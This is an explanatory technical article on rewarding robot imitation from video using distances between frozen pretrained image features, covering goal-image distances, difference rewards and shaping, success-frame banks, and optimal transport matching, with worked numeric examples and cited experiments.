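# Rewards for imitation from pretrained image features and distances to expert observations

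## Learning a task from video without actions or a reward

Imitation from observation means learning a behaviour from camera images recorded during an expert's demonstration, without knowing which actions the expert took. One approach uses a vision model already trained on ordinary photographs or video. The model turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and the agent earns more reward the closer the numbers for its images are to those for the expert's.

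A robot arm with a camera might have to learn to open a drawer from a single video, the demonstration, of another arm doing it. It has no record of the motor commands behind the video and no formula for scoring its attempts. Researchers use a simulated version of this exercise, drawer-open, which is one of 50 tasks in Meta-World. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) describes Meta-World as the standard benchmark for testing frozen video encoders in control. Meta-World comes with hand-written programs that act as the expert. In that paper's tests, the program opened the drawer every time and random movement never did, so demonstrations are easy to make and an agent is unlikely to succeed by luck.

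### Policies, rewards and the missing actions

At each time step $t$ the arm receives an observation $o_t$, here a camera image. Its policy $\pi$ is the rule, in practice a neural network, that turns the observation into an action $a_t$, such as a small movement of the gripper. One complete attempt at the task is a rollout. A reward $r_t$ is a number that scores what happened at step $t$, and reinforcement learning is trial and error on that number: the arm makes an attempt, collects its rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

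$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, for instance 0.99, makes early reward count for slightly more than late reward.

In a simulator, a programmer can measure how far an object such as a drawer has moved and write the reward by hand. With a real robot, that measurement may not be available. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* that even in simulation, writing the reward is tedious when a task has several steps in a strict order.

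Behaviour cloning needs no reward. It is supervised learning on pairs of an expert observation $o^e_t$ and the expert action $a^e_t$ that followed it, with the policy fitted to make the average of $\|a^e_t - \pi(o^e_t)\|^2$ small. The method needs no practice in the environment, but it is fragile. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, describe how one wrong action can carry the agent into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where its next action is a guess. Behaviour cloning can't be applied to the drawer video at all, because the video doesn't include the actions $a^e_t$ needed to fit the policy.

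Videos usually don't record the demonstrator's actions. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) gives the example of online videos of people performing tasks, which show the movements but not the muscle commands behind them. Having the actions would not always help. As Burnwal and colleagues note, a slow robot cannot copy the actions of a fast one, but it may still be able to reach the same result.

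There are two broad ways to learn a task from video without actions or a reward, and the survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) covers both. The first is to reconstruct the actions. In behavioural cloning from observation, a method that Torabi and colleagues describe, the agent follows an exploratory policy and learns an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that led from one observation to the next. It uses this model to infer the missing actions in the demonstration, then clones them. Several related methods assume that a single action is enough to get from each frame to the next, which fails if the expert moves faster than the agent can. The second way is to extract a reward from the video without inferring the expert's actions. The agent then finds its own actions by reinforcement learning.

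### Why comparing pixels fails

The simplest reward of this sort compares the arm's current image with the last image of the video, pixel by pixel. Suppose the front edge of the drawer is a single white column, 100 pixels high, on a black background, with white as 1 and black as 0. When the drawer is in exactly the right place, the squared difference between the two images is 0. When it is one column out, 100 pixels are white only in the first image and another 100 only in the second, so the difference is 200. The difference is also 200 when the drawer is fifty columns out, so the reward doesn't improve as the arm moves the drawer closer, until the drawer is exactly in place.

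Real edges are wider than one pixel, so the pixel distance to the goal image drops slightly less abruptly near the goal, but it still barely changes farther away. *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (2019) plots this distance during a successful run of a simulated point mass. The distance stays at the same noisy level for the four seconds before the agent arrives. Even after arrival it never reaches zero, because no two observations match exactly.

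A small camera shift makes the problem worse because it moves every edge in the scene and changes nearly every pixel outside plain surfaces. Bumping the tripod can reduce the arm's reward more than leaving the drawer shut. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) tested whether shifting two distorted versions of an image sideways changed which one a similarity measure rated closer to the unshifted original. On images 64 pixels wide, the ranking by pixel distance changed in 12.3% of cases after a shift of one pixel and in 28.8% after three. In a separate test, people judged pairs of images one pixel apart to be the same 80.7% of the time.

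Ghildyal and Liu ran the same test on LPIPS, a measure that compares a pretrained network's internal features instead of pixels. Its result flipped in 6.8% of cases with a one-pixel shift and 9.7% with a three-pixel shift. Their results on 256-pixel images are closer to robot practice, since most encoders take images around 224 pixels wide. On those images, LPIPS flipped slightly less often than raw pixels with a one-pixel shift (2.8% against 3.6%) and much less often with a three-pixel shift (3.8% against 10.8%).

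Experiments in control also support this. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) trained a small encoder on images from the robot's own environment and rewarded the agent for closeness to a goal image in the encoder's output. When they changed only the reward on a simulated pushing task, the agent learned faster from encoder distance than from pixel error. On a real arm, their method left a puck 4.5 cm from its target on average, compared with 14.9 cm for a baseline with a pixel reward. That baseline also had to learn its policy from raw images, so the simulated comparison better isolates the effect of the reward.

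Replacing pixel distance with distance between features does not automatically help, and much depends on how the features were obtained. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) tested both on arranging a simulated rope of pearls, with clean images and a fixed background. Pixel distance led to a median error of 0.54, and distance in the features of an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and rebuild its input) led to 0.59. An objective learned from examples of success reached 0.27. In the same paper's experiments with real images and unfamiliar objects, pixel distance was a poor guide.

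### What the pretrained encoders learned to do

An encoder $f$ takes an image $o$ and returns a feature vector $z = f(o)$. A pretrained encoder has already learned this mapping from a large collection of images or video, and a frozen one keeps its weights fixed from then on. The hope is that two views of an open drawer land close together even if the camera has moved slightly, and that a closed drawer lands further off. The main kinds differ in the exercise that shaped their features:

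- Image classifiers, such as the ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs, learn to name what a picture shows from a fixed list of categories.
- Contrastive encoders learn to give matching vectors to two altered copies of the same photograph and different vectors to different photographs, as in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020).
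- Self-distillation encoders learn to predict, from one view of an image, what a slowly updated copy of the same network outputs for another view. The DINO family works this way, and Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, scaled it to 7 billion parameters with frozen use in mind.
- CLIP, from Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, learned which caption goes with which image on 400 million pairs.
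- The masked autoencoder (MAE) of He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, learns to fill in the missing pixels after about 75% of an image's patches have been hidden.
- V-JEPA 2, from Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, learned from over a million hours of video to predict the feature vectors of hidden parts of a clip, leaving out unpredictable detail such as the exact position of each blade of grass.

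None of these training objectives measures progress on a task, so if distances between the resulting vectors track the opening of a drawer, that is a by-product of training.

### From two videos to a better policy

The reward method itself has five steps, which the arm repeats for every attempt.

1. Encode the frames. The same frozen encoder turns the rollout $o_1,\dots,o_T$ and the demonstration $\tilde o_1,\dots,\tilde o_J$ into feature vectors. The demonstration needs this only once. For a video encoder a "frame" is really a short clip: *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, for example, uses the last 16 steps.
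2. Measure distances. Each rollout frame $t$ and each demonstration frame $j$ give a number $d_{t,j}$, often one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Two videos of 125 frames each give 15,625 such numbers.
3. Align the two videos. The arm may need forty frames to reach the handle where the expert needed twenty, so comparing frame 20 with frame 20 would punish it for being slow. An alignment sets weights $w_{t,j}$ that say how much demonstration frame $j$ counts for rollout frame $t$.
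4. Turn the result into rewards. Frame $t$ of the rollout earns $r_t = -\sum_j w_{t,j}\, d_{t,j}$, which is higher the closer it lies to its partners in the demonstration.
5. Update the policy. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm takes the agent's observations, actions and new rewards, adjusts the policy, and the arm tries again.

Only the last step uses actions, and these are the agent's own, which are already available, so the expert needs to provide only images. A simpler variant skips the alignment and uses a single goal image, usually the last frame of the demonstration.

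Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods*, ran this sequence with 14 frozen encoders on 21 simulated tasks. They used one demonstration for each task and trained each policy for a million environment steps. They call the result a visual reward function. Like the drawer-opening arm, their policies took only camera images as input. But their training algorithm, ROT, starts with behaviour cloning and keeps a cloning term afterwards, so it uses the expert's actions. Hu and colleagues still consider the quality of the reward decisive, because scores with MAE features stayed near zero despite the cloning.

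Huey and colleagues used no expert actions. They computed rewards from ResNet-50 features and cosine distances on ten Meta-World tasks. They used images only to compute the reward, and gave the policies the simulator's internal state as input. Each experiment therefore makes the drawer problem easier in one respect, by supplying either the expert's actions or a policy input that a camera alone would not provide. Success rates from the two experiments are not directly comparable.

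### Adversarial imitation

A distance reward is not the only reward that an action-free video can supply. In adversarial imitation, a second network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's data from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for fooling it. Burnwal and colleagues give the usual form. If $c$ is the probability the discriminator assigns to "expert", the reward is

$$r = \log c - \log(1-c).$$

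The original method gives the discriminator both states and actions. Versions for imitation from observation give it only states or images, and the choice of input matters. Torabi and colleagues describe two agents circling a ring at the same speed in opposite directions. Because the agents visit the same places equally often, a discriminator can distinguish them from pairs of successive states but not from single states.

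The reward in this scheme keeps changing because training alternates between the discriminator and the policy. If the agent ever matched the expert perfectly, the best possible discriminator would output $c = 1/2$ everywhere and the reward would be zero. With a frozen encoder and a fixed demonstration, the same rollout earns the same reward throughout training. But a discriminator trains on the task's own images, so it can learn that the handle matters more than the tabletop, which a frozen encoder cannot. It can just as easily learn to rely on a difference in camera angle, and one method that Torabi and colleagues review adds another classifier to force the discriminator's early layers to ignore the viewpoint.

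### Pretrained features as the policy's input

Much of the literature on pretrained vision models in robotics uses the encoder to replace the policy's raw camera image with a feature vector, while the learning signal comes from expert actions or a hand-written reward. Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, found that policies trained on such features can match or beat policies that receive the true state of the simulator. This is weak evidence that the features would also make good rewards, because a policy network can learn to pick out the few numbers in the vector that encode the drawer's position and ignore the rest, while a plain distance adds up the differences in all of them. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the encoder that did best as an input for behaviour cloning came second to last as a source of rewards.

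Recent systems mostly use pretrained features as inputs rather than to compute rewards. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) freezes the encoder of V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of V-JEPA 2, and trains a model to predict future feature vectors and generate actions together. Assran and colleagues trained a predictor on frozen V-JEPA 2 features with less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Their robot arms then picked up and placed objects by planning towards goal images, without reward-driven training on the task.

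*Future Representation Distillation for Imagination-free World Action Models* (2026) uses action-free videos of the target task to train the encoder. In one experiment, the videos show a two-armed Franka robot performing three multi-step tasks, with 50 recordings of each. The part of the system that produces movements learns only from action-labelled demonstrations of simpler tasks on another robot. This avoids trial and error but requires recorded actions for a related task. The drawer-opening arm has no such recordings, so it has to practise, and what it learns depends on the distances.

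## Scoring a frame by its distance to a goal image

The simplest distance reward compares each of the arm's camera frames $o$ with a single goal image $o_g$, which here shows the drawer fully open. The frozen encoder $f$ maps these images to feature vectors $z = f(o)$ and $g = f(o_g)$, and the reward is the negative distance between $z$ and $g$.

### Euclidean, squared and cosine distance

Three versions of this reward are common:

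$$-\|z-g\|_2, \qquad -\|z-g\|_2^2, \qquad \frac{z\cdot g}{\|z\|_2\,\|g\|_2}-1.$$

The first uses the straight-line (Euclidean) distance and the second uses its square. The third is minus the cosine distance, which ignores the lengths of the vectors.

Cosine and Euclidean rewards can rank frames differently. If the goal vector is $(3,4)$, a frame with vector $(6,8)$ points in the same direction, so its cosine similarity is 1, the highest possible, but its Euclidean distance is 5. A frame with vector $(4,3)$ has a similarity of $24/25 = 0.96$ and a distance of only 1.41. The cosine reward therefore ranks $(6,8)$ first, while the Euclidean reward ranks $(4,3)$ first. Which ranking is right depends on whether a vector's length carries information about the task. CLIP's training objective uses only cosine similarity, which makes cosine the natural choice for that encoder. Rescaling every vector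 to length 1 makes the two rankings identical, because then $\|z-g\|_2^2 = 2 - 2\,z\cdot g$.

Squaring the distance doesn't change which of two frames is closer to the goal, but it changes how much the reward rises when the distance shrinks. Reducing the distance from 5 to 4.9 raises the Euclidean reward by 0.1 and the squared reward by 0.99. Reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 also raises the Euclidean reward by 0.1, but raises the squared reward by only 0.03. The squared reward therefore gives a strong signal far from the goal and a weak one for the last small correction.

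Some encoders output one vector per image patch instead of one for the whole image. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) uses I-JEPA, an image-only relative of V-JEPA 2, to turn each image into 256 patch vectors of 1,280 numbers each. The paper's distance is the average squared difference over all 327,680 numbers, so a patch of blank wall counts as much as a patch showing the object.

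### Rewarding the fall in distance

A common variant is the difference reward, which rewards the arm for getting closer to the goal at each step. The reward for a step from frame $o$ to frame $o'$ is $S(o') - S(o)$, where $S(o) = -\|f(o)-g\|_2$. *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity* (Lee, Szot and colleagues, 2021) used this form with a learned estimate of closeness to the goal. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) applied it to distances between frozen features.

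If the distances during an attempt are 5, 3, 4 and 1, the rewards are +2, −1 and +3. They add up to 4, the starting distance minus the final one, because the intermediate distances cancel. The arm gains nothing by moving back and forth, since each retreat subtracts as much as the next approach adds. If the reward counted approaches but ignored retreats, the arm could collect +1 repeatedly by swinging between distances 4 and 3.

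The difference reward is closely related to the raw distance reward. Adding and subtracting $\gamma S(o')$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, gives

$$S(o')-S(o) = (1-\gamma)\,S(o') + \big(\gamma S(o') - S(o)\big).$$

The first term is the raw distance reward multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The bracket has the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where the potential $\Phi$ is a function of the state. Adding a term of this form to a reward is called potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any potential.

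*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The agent cannot influence the starting state $s_0$. If the potential is bounded and the attempt never ends, the other term shrinks to zero, so shaping adds the same constant to every policy's total. Ma and colleagues interpret the difference reward this way, as a raw distance reward plus a shaping term that makes learning more efficient.

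Real attempts are finite, however, and Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee then holds only if the agent's actions don't affect the leftover term at the end. The usual way to meet this condition is to set the potential to zero in every final state. The plain difference reward doesn't meet it, because its final potential is minus the final distance, which the arm's actions affect.

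In a 100-step attempt with $\gamma = 0.99$, the last frame's distance gets about 37% of the total weight that the difference reward puts on the frames after the start, compared with less than 1% under the raw reward. The extra weight on the ending probably helps in a task like opening a drawer, where the final position matters most.

### An agent that waits

Suppose the arm starts at distance 5 and never moves. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no time limit, its raw Euclidean reward adds up to −500. An arm that jumps to distance 1 on its first step and stays there gets −100. The difference reward gives totals of 0 and +4. The second arm scores higher under both rewards, and the gaps of 400 and 4 differ only by the factor $1-\gamma$.

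The raw reward is −5 for each step the arm waits at distance 5, whereas the difference reward is zero for waiting at any distance, so only discounting penalizes delay. If the arm pauses for two steps before following the path 5, 3, 4, 1, its undiscounted raw total falls from −8 to −18, while its difference total stays at 4. The difference reward therefore penalizes a robot much less for being slower than the expert.

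The sign of the reward also matters when attempts end as soon as the drawer is open. If the reward is the cosine similarity itself, without the −1, an arm that hovers just short of the goal for 50 steps at a similarity of 0.9 gets a total reward of 45, while an arm that finishes at once gets 1. With the −1, the totals are −5 for hovering and 0 for finishing. When attempts have a fixed length, the constant does not change which policy is best.

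### From one target image to several steps

Robots were learning from distances to target images well before the current encoders existed. In *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016) objected that this requires the robot to be able to produce nearly the same picture as the target, which rules out a different door or room. They also objected that a target image doesn't show which parts of the picture matter, so a change in the door's colour from light and shadow may affect the distance more than whether the door is open.

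Their alternative kept frozen features, taken from an ImageNet classifier called Inception, but replaced the target image with a series of steps learned from about a dozen phone videos per task:

1. An algorithm cuts each video into a chosen number of segments, placing the cuts so that the features vary as little as possible within each segment. Nobody labels the steps.
2. For each step, a small classifier learns to score how strongly a frame belongs to it.
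3. A weighted sum combines the scores into one reward, $R = \sum_{i=2}^{n} 2^{\,i-1} R_i$. The starting step earns nothing, and each later step can earn twice as much as the one before.

The most basic form of their model is a close relative of the squared distance. It fits a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$ to each feature and uses the logarithm of the resulting Gaussian as the reward, which, apart from a constant, is

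$$-\sum_i \frac{(z_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}.$$

One variant replaces the goal image with an average over example frames and gives less weight to features that vary a lot among those frames. This partly answers the second objection, but the method failed when it used too many features. On the pouring videos, it classified steps well with the 32 to 64 most discriminative features, but its accuracy fell to 0% with 8,192. A linear classifier, which learns its own weight for each feature, still worked with all 1,453,824.

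On test videos divided into two steps, the linear classifier's output overlapped with human-marked steps by 75.0% for door opening and 69.2% for pouring, roughly double the random baseline. With three steps, the overlap fell to 53.6% and 49.6%. One pouring reward stayed flat while the glass filled, probably because the clear liquid looked too much like the clear glass.

The door reward was still accurate enough to train a real arm. Sermanet and colleagues started with a motion recorded by guiding the arm by hand, which opened the door about 10% of the time. After 11 rounds of 10 attempts, the arm opened it every time. It learned about as fast as an arm whose reward came from a motion sensor in the door handle, even when the reward videos showed only humans or other doors. The experiment is good evidence that the reward works. It is weaker evidence that a robot can learn the whole task from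 video, because the arm started with a robot motion that sometimes succeeded and its policy took joint angles as input instead of images.

### Goal pictures from outside the scene

To get a goal image from the robot's own scene, somebody usually has to complete the task first and photograph the result. *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (Cui, Niekum and colleagues, 2022) tests whether an internet photo, a drawing or a written instruction could replace such an image.

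They compared the raw feature vectors and also the changes between vectors. In the second version, the user supplies a picture of a closed drawer, $g_0$, as well as an open one, $g_1$, and the score for the robot's frame $o_t$ is

$$\cos\big(f(o_t)-f(o_0),\; f(g_1)-f(g_0)\big).$$

The subtraction removes much of what the two pictures share, such as the room and the colour of the furniture. With picture goals, comparing the changes by cosine similarity separated finished from unfinished frames best. With text goals, Euclidean distance between the changes did better.

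In their main test, which measured retrieval, they ranked frames of a simulated robot working in a kitchen by similarity to the goal image and measured what percentage of the top 25 showed the completed task. Random choice would have scored 11.4%. MoCo, in the table below, is a contrastive encoder trained on ImageNet.

| Form of the goal | ResNet-50 | MoCo | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image from the same kitchen | 77.7% | 86.8% | 90.8% |
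| Internet photo | 29.9% | 43.3% | 60.7% |
| Drawing | 24.8% | 29.3% | 41.9% |
| Text | – | – | 9.8% |

The averages combine tasks with widely different scores. With internet photos, CLIP scored 92.0% on opening a microwave and 13.3% on turning one of the stove knobs. In a harder version that mixed frames from all the tasks, CLIP did nearly 14 times as well as random choice. But on real hand-held videos of people opening things, it barely beat random choice, and the two ImageNet encoders did substantially better.

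Cui and colleagues also used the scores as rewards in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded attempts. With well-matched internet photos as goals, the policy reached 90.77% of the expert's return, compared with 80.67% for behaviour cloning on the same data. This is an easy test of a reward, because the agent cannot search for new frames that score well without completing the task. Ma and colleagues let agents and planners search for high rewards, and found that distances in existing pretrained features made poor rewards.

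Cui and colleagues also report that the robot arm often hid the object, so they frequently had to remove the arm from the camera's view. They add that their approach doesn't suit tasks where success depends on an object's location rather than on a visible change in the object.

### Banks of successful endings

Averaging a frame's scores over several goal images made the signal less noisy in Cui and colleagues' tests. Averaging is less suitable when successful outcomes can look quite different. For example, if a cube may rest on either side of a container, a frame that perfectly matches the goal images for one side still gets a mediocre average because it doesn't match the images for the other.

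Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, propose comparing each new ending only with the most similar successful ones. They start from a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements, and reuse a frozen copy of its visual encoder to compute rewards. The final frames of successful demonstrations form a reference bank. For a new frame with feature vector $z$, scaled to length 1, the method finds the $k$ nearest vectors $u$ in the bank, a set written $\mathcal N_k(z)$, and computes

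$$d(z) = \frac1k\sum_{u\in \mathcal N_k(z)}\|z-u\|_2^2, \qquad s(z) = e^{-d(z)/\tau}.$$

The score $s$ lies between 0 and 1 but is not a probability of success. The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly the score drops as the distance grows. A mean squared distance of 0.2, which corresponds to an average cosine similarity of 0.9, gives a score of 0.37 when $\tau = 0.2$ and 0.02 when $\tau = 0.05$.

A single frame might match the bank by accident, for example as the cube passes through the right place. An optional persistence check therefore takes the lowest score over a short window at the end of the attempt, so scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give a reward of 0.3. All earlier steps get zero reward. The method judges success or failure by comparing the score with a threshold fixed beforehand.

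*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* is a proposal, published in September 2026 before its policy-improvement experiments had been run. The paper does report that a real arm placed a cube in a container in 28 of 50 trials, but these trials tested the original policy, which had learned by imitating 245 demonstrations. Schaffer and colleagues had not yet tested whether the score separates successes from near misses. They aim to accept at most 2% of failures as successes and to recognise at least 90% of successes.

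### When the path leads away from the goal

Schaffer and colleagues reward only the ending because similarity to the final state usually doesn't rise steadily along a valid path. Suppose the drawer-opening arm starts with its gripper pressed against the drawer front, just below the handle. It has to back away, rise and come forward again, and backing away can make the camera frame less like the goal image.

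Suppose the arm starts at distance 5 and the detour takes it through 6 and 7 before it reaches 1. After two steps, the undiscounted raw reward is −13 for the detour and −10 for staying still. After three steps, the totals are −14 and −15, so the detour scores higher, but only if the arm completes it. The difference reward has the same problem, since it gives −1, −1 and +6 over the three steps.

Liu, Fang and colleagues proved in *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) that a planner can fail on such a detour even when its predictions are perfect. In their example, the agent moves along the curve $(s, s^2)$ towards a goal at $(2,4)$, and each action either leaves it in place or moves it a little further along. The squared distance to the goal is 15.3 at $s=-1.5$, 18 at $s=-1$, 20 at $s=0$ and 10 at $s=1$. From any start between −1.5 and −1, a planner that looks five actions ahead gets its best score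 by never moving.

The same thing happens with real encoders. Mylonas and Spyropoulos placed a ball at 688 positions in a simulated space divided by a wall with a doorway, and compared I-JEPA feature distances with the shortest route to the goal. They repeated this for 16 combinations of layout and goal. For pairs of positions across the wall from the goal, the position with the smaller feature distance had the shorter route 48.5% of the time, which is about chance. Near the doorway, 39.2% of the steps that shortened the route increased the feature distance. The ball reached the goal in 4 of the 23 planning trials where the wall blocked the straight line to the goal. Maps of DINOv2 distances showed similar errors.

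Distances between image features can fail to track the true straight-line distance to a goal, which is itself misleading when a wall is in the way. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examined the frozen encoder of a world model, a network that predicts future feature vectors, in a two-room environment. A linear readout fitted on 350 positions recovered the agent's location from the features almost perfectly on 150 others, with an $R^2$ of 0.99, but the Euclidean distance between feature vectors did not rise consistently with the true distance.

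Distance to a goal image is more reliable when the goal is near. In another two-room test, *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports that planning with Euclidean feature distance succeeded for 99.8% of the nearest fifth of goals and 7.6% of the farthest fifth. Earlier frames of a demonstration can serve as nearer targets, including those in which the expert backs away from the drawer, but a reward based only on the last frame doesn't use them.

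## Matching a whole attempt to a demonstration frame by frame

The most direct way to use every frame of a demonstration is to compare frame 1 of the rollout with frame 1 of the demonstration, frame 2 with frame 2, and so on. The reward for frame $t$ is then $r_t = -d_{t,t}$.

A single pause in the demonstration can make this reward rank a failed attempt above a successful one. Suppose the feature distance between two frames equals the difference in how far the drawer is open. The expert waits for three frames before pulling, so the openings in the demonstration are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. An arm that pulls at once and then holds the drawer open goes through 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3. Its distances from the demonstration are 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, for a total reward of −9, while an arm that never touches the drawer gets a higher reward of −6.

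One fix is to compare each rollout frame with the nearest demonstration frame, whatever its time. The arm that pulls at once now gets 0, the best possible total. But so does the arm that never moves, because all its frames match the first frame of the demonstration. Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, tried this reward on nine Meta-World tasks, measuring distances between simulator states instead of image features, and the agents never succeeded at any of them. In offline reinforcement learning, however, where the agent can't try standing still, the nearest-frame reward did about as well as the more complex optimal transport reward (a combined score of 758 against 752 on nine simulated locomotion datasets).

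### The optimal transport reward

Optimal transport also lets frames match across different times, but the rollout must account for the whole demonstration. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) compares it to reshaping one pile of sand into another with the least effort. Each of the $T$ rollout frames holds $1/T$ of the sand, each of the $J$ demonstration frames must receive $1/J$ of it, and moving sand between two frames takes more effort the less alike they are. The reward takes five steps to compute.

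1. Fill in the cost matrix with the distances $d_{t,j}$ between rollout and demonstration frames, usually cosine distances.

2. Define the allowed matchings. A transport plan is a table of weights $w_{t,j}\ge 0$ in which every row adds up to $1/T$ and every column to $1/J$. A frame may split its weight among several partners.

3. Look for the plan that minimises

$$\sum_{t,j} w_{t,j}\,d_{t,j} - \varepsilon H(w), \qquad H(w) = -\sum_{t,j} w_{t,j}\log w_{t,j}.$$

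The entropy $H$ is larger when the weights are more spread out, so a larger $\varepsilon$ gives a more blurred plan.

4. Solve for the plan with Sinkhorn iterations. The solution has the form $w_{t,j} = u_t K_{t,j} v_j$ with $K_{t,j} = e^{-d_{t,j}/\varepsilon}$. The algorithm starts with every $v_j = 1$ and alternates between

$$u_t = \frac{1/T}{\sum_j K_{t,j}v_j} \qquad\text{and}\qquad v_j = \frac{1/J}{\sum_t K_{t,j}u_t}.$$

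The first update corrects the row sums and the second corrects the column sums. Each update usually throws off the other's sums slightly, but the errors shrink with every round.

5. Give each rollout frame the reward $r_t = -\sum_j w_{t,j}\,d_{t,j}$.

The entropy term mainly speeds up the computation. For two videos of $N$ frames each, an exact solver needs on the order of $N^3\log N$ operations, while one Sinkhorn round needs $N^2$. *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* (Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2023) points out that the rewards of one rollout add up to minus its transport cost. An agent that increases its total reward therefore brings its whole rollout closer to the demonstration.

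In a three-frame example, the demonstration shows the drawer closed, half open and open. The arm is slower and ends with the drawer half open. The cosine distances are:

| Rollout frame | To "closed" | To "half open" | To "open" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, closed | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2, slightly open | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 3, half open | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

Without the entropy term, the plan with the lowest transport cost puts a weight of 1/3 on each diagonal entry. That cost is $(0+0.05+0.10)/3 = 0.05$, and the three rewards are 0, −0.017 and −0.033. Rollout frame 3 looks exactly like the half-open frame, but the plan pairs it with the open one, because some rollout frame must be matched to the open frame and the other two are farther from it. The arm therefore loses reward for not finishing, which the nearest-frame rule would have missed. The division of reward among the frames is less sensible,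 because the reward falls steadily while the drawer opens.

The choice of $\varepsilon$ can reverse that pattern. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about 93% of the weight stays on the diagonal. With $\varepsilon = 1$, all nine weights lie between 0.10 and 0.12, and the rewards become −0.042, −0.030 and −0.022. Each frame is then effectively scored by its average distance to the entire demonstration. Zhu and colleagues advise setting $\varepsilon$ on the same scale as typical costs, since a much smaller value makes the iterations slow and numerically unstable, and a much larger one hides the differences between frames. Huey and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 1$ on Meta-World. Their ResNet-50 features are normally nonnegative, which keeps the cosine distances below 1. Unless they rescaled the distances, their optimal transport baselines used plans that spread each frame's weight widely across the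 demonstration.

*Teach a Robot to FISH* (Haldar, Pari and colleagues, 2023) used the optimal transport reward to train real robots. Each task had one to three demonstrations, less than a minute in all, and up to 20 minutes of practice. A weak policy built from the demonstrations proposed each action, and a second policy learned to correct it through reinforcement learning on the reward. On a mobile robot opening a drawer from varying starting positions, the weak policy succeeded in one of five trials and the corrected policy in all five. The corrected policy's average success rate over nine tasks was 93%.

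These demonstrations included actions, however, and Haldar and colleagues used them both to build the weak policy and to train the encoder by behaviour cloning before freezing it. Their result is therefore better evidence for the matching method than for generic features.

Chang and colleagues needed no expert actions and computed distances between simulator states instead of images. Their agents learned from one expert trajectory and reached 95% to 105% of the expert's return on four simulated locomotion tasks and 74% on a fifth, which used a humanoid. Optimal transport can therefore provide enough guidance to learn a movement from scratch when the distances are good.

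### Blind to order, and still sensitive to pauses

*Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example to show that the transport plan ignores the order of frames. The demonstration (A, A, B) waits at A and then goes to B. The rollout (A, B, A) goes to B and comes back. The plan pairs the rollout's two A frames with the demonstration's two A frames, and B with B. Every distance is zero, so the rollout gets the highest possible reward although it ends in the wrong place. The plan treats each video as what Zhu and colleagues call a "bag of states".

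This may do little harm for a drawer, because the drawer can't be fully open before it is half open. In Meta-World's stick-push task, the arm has to pick up a stick and push a bottle with it, but nothing stops it from going to the bottle first. Huey and colleagues found transport plans on this task that paired late frames of the demonstration with early frames of the rollout.

Chang and colleagues account for some of the order by matching pairs of successive states. The demonstration (A, A, B) contains the steps A→A and A→B, while the rollout (A, B, A) contains A→B and B→A, so they no longer match exactly. But a rollout that performs two long stages in the wrong order would still differ from the demonstration only in the few steps where one stage meets the next.

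Optimal transport doesn't solve the pause problem either. In the drawer example, where distance equals the difference in opening and neither arm ever closes the drawer, pairing the frames in order is an optimal plan. The totals are therefore the earlier ones divided by 7, which gives −9/7 for the arm that pulls at once and −6/7 for the one that never moves. The expert spent four of its seven frames with the drawer closed, so four sevenths of any rollout's weight must be matched to closed-drawer frames.

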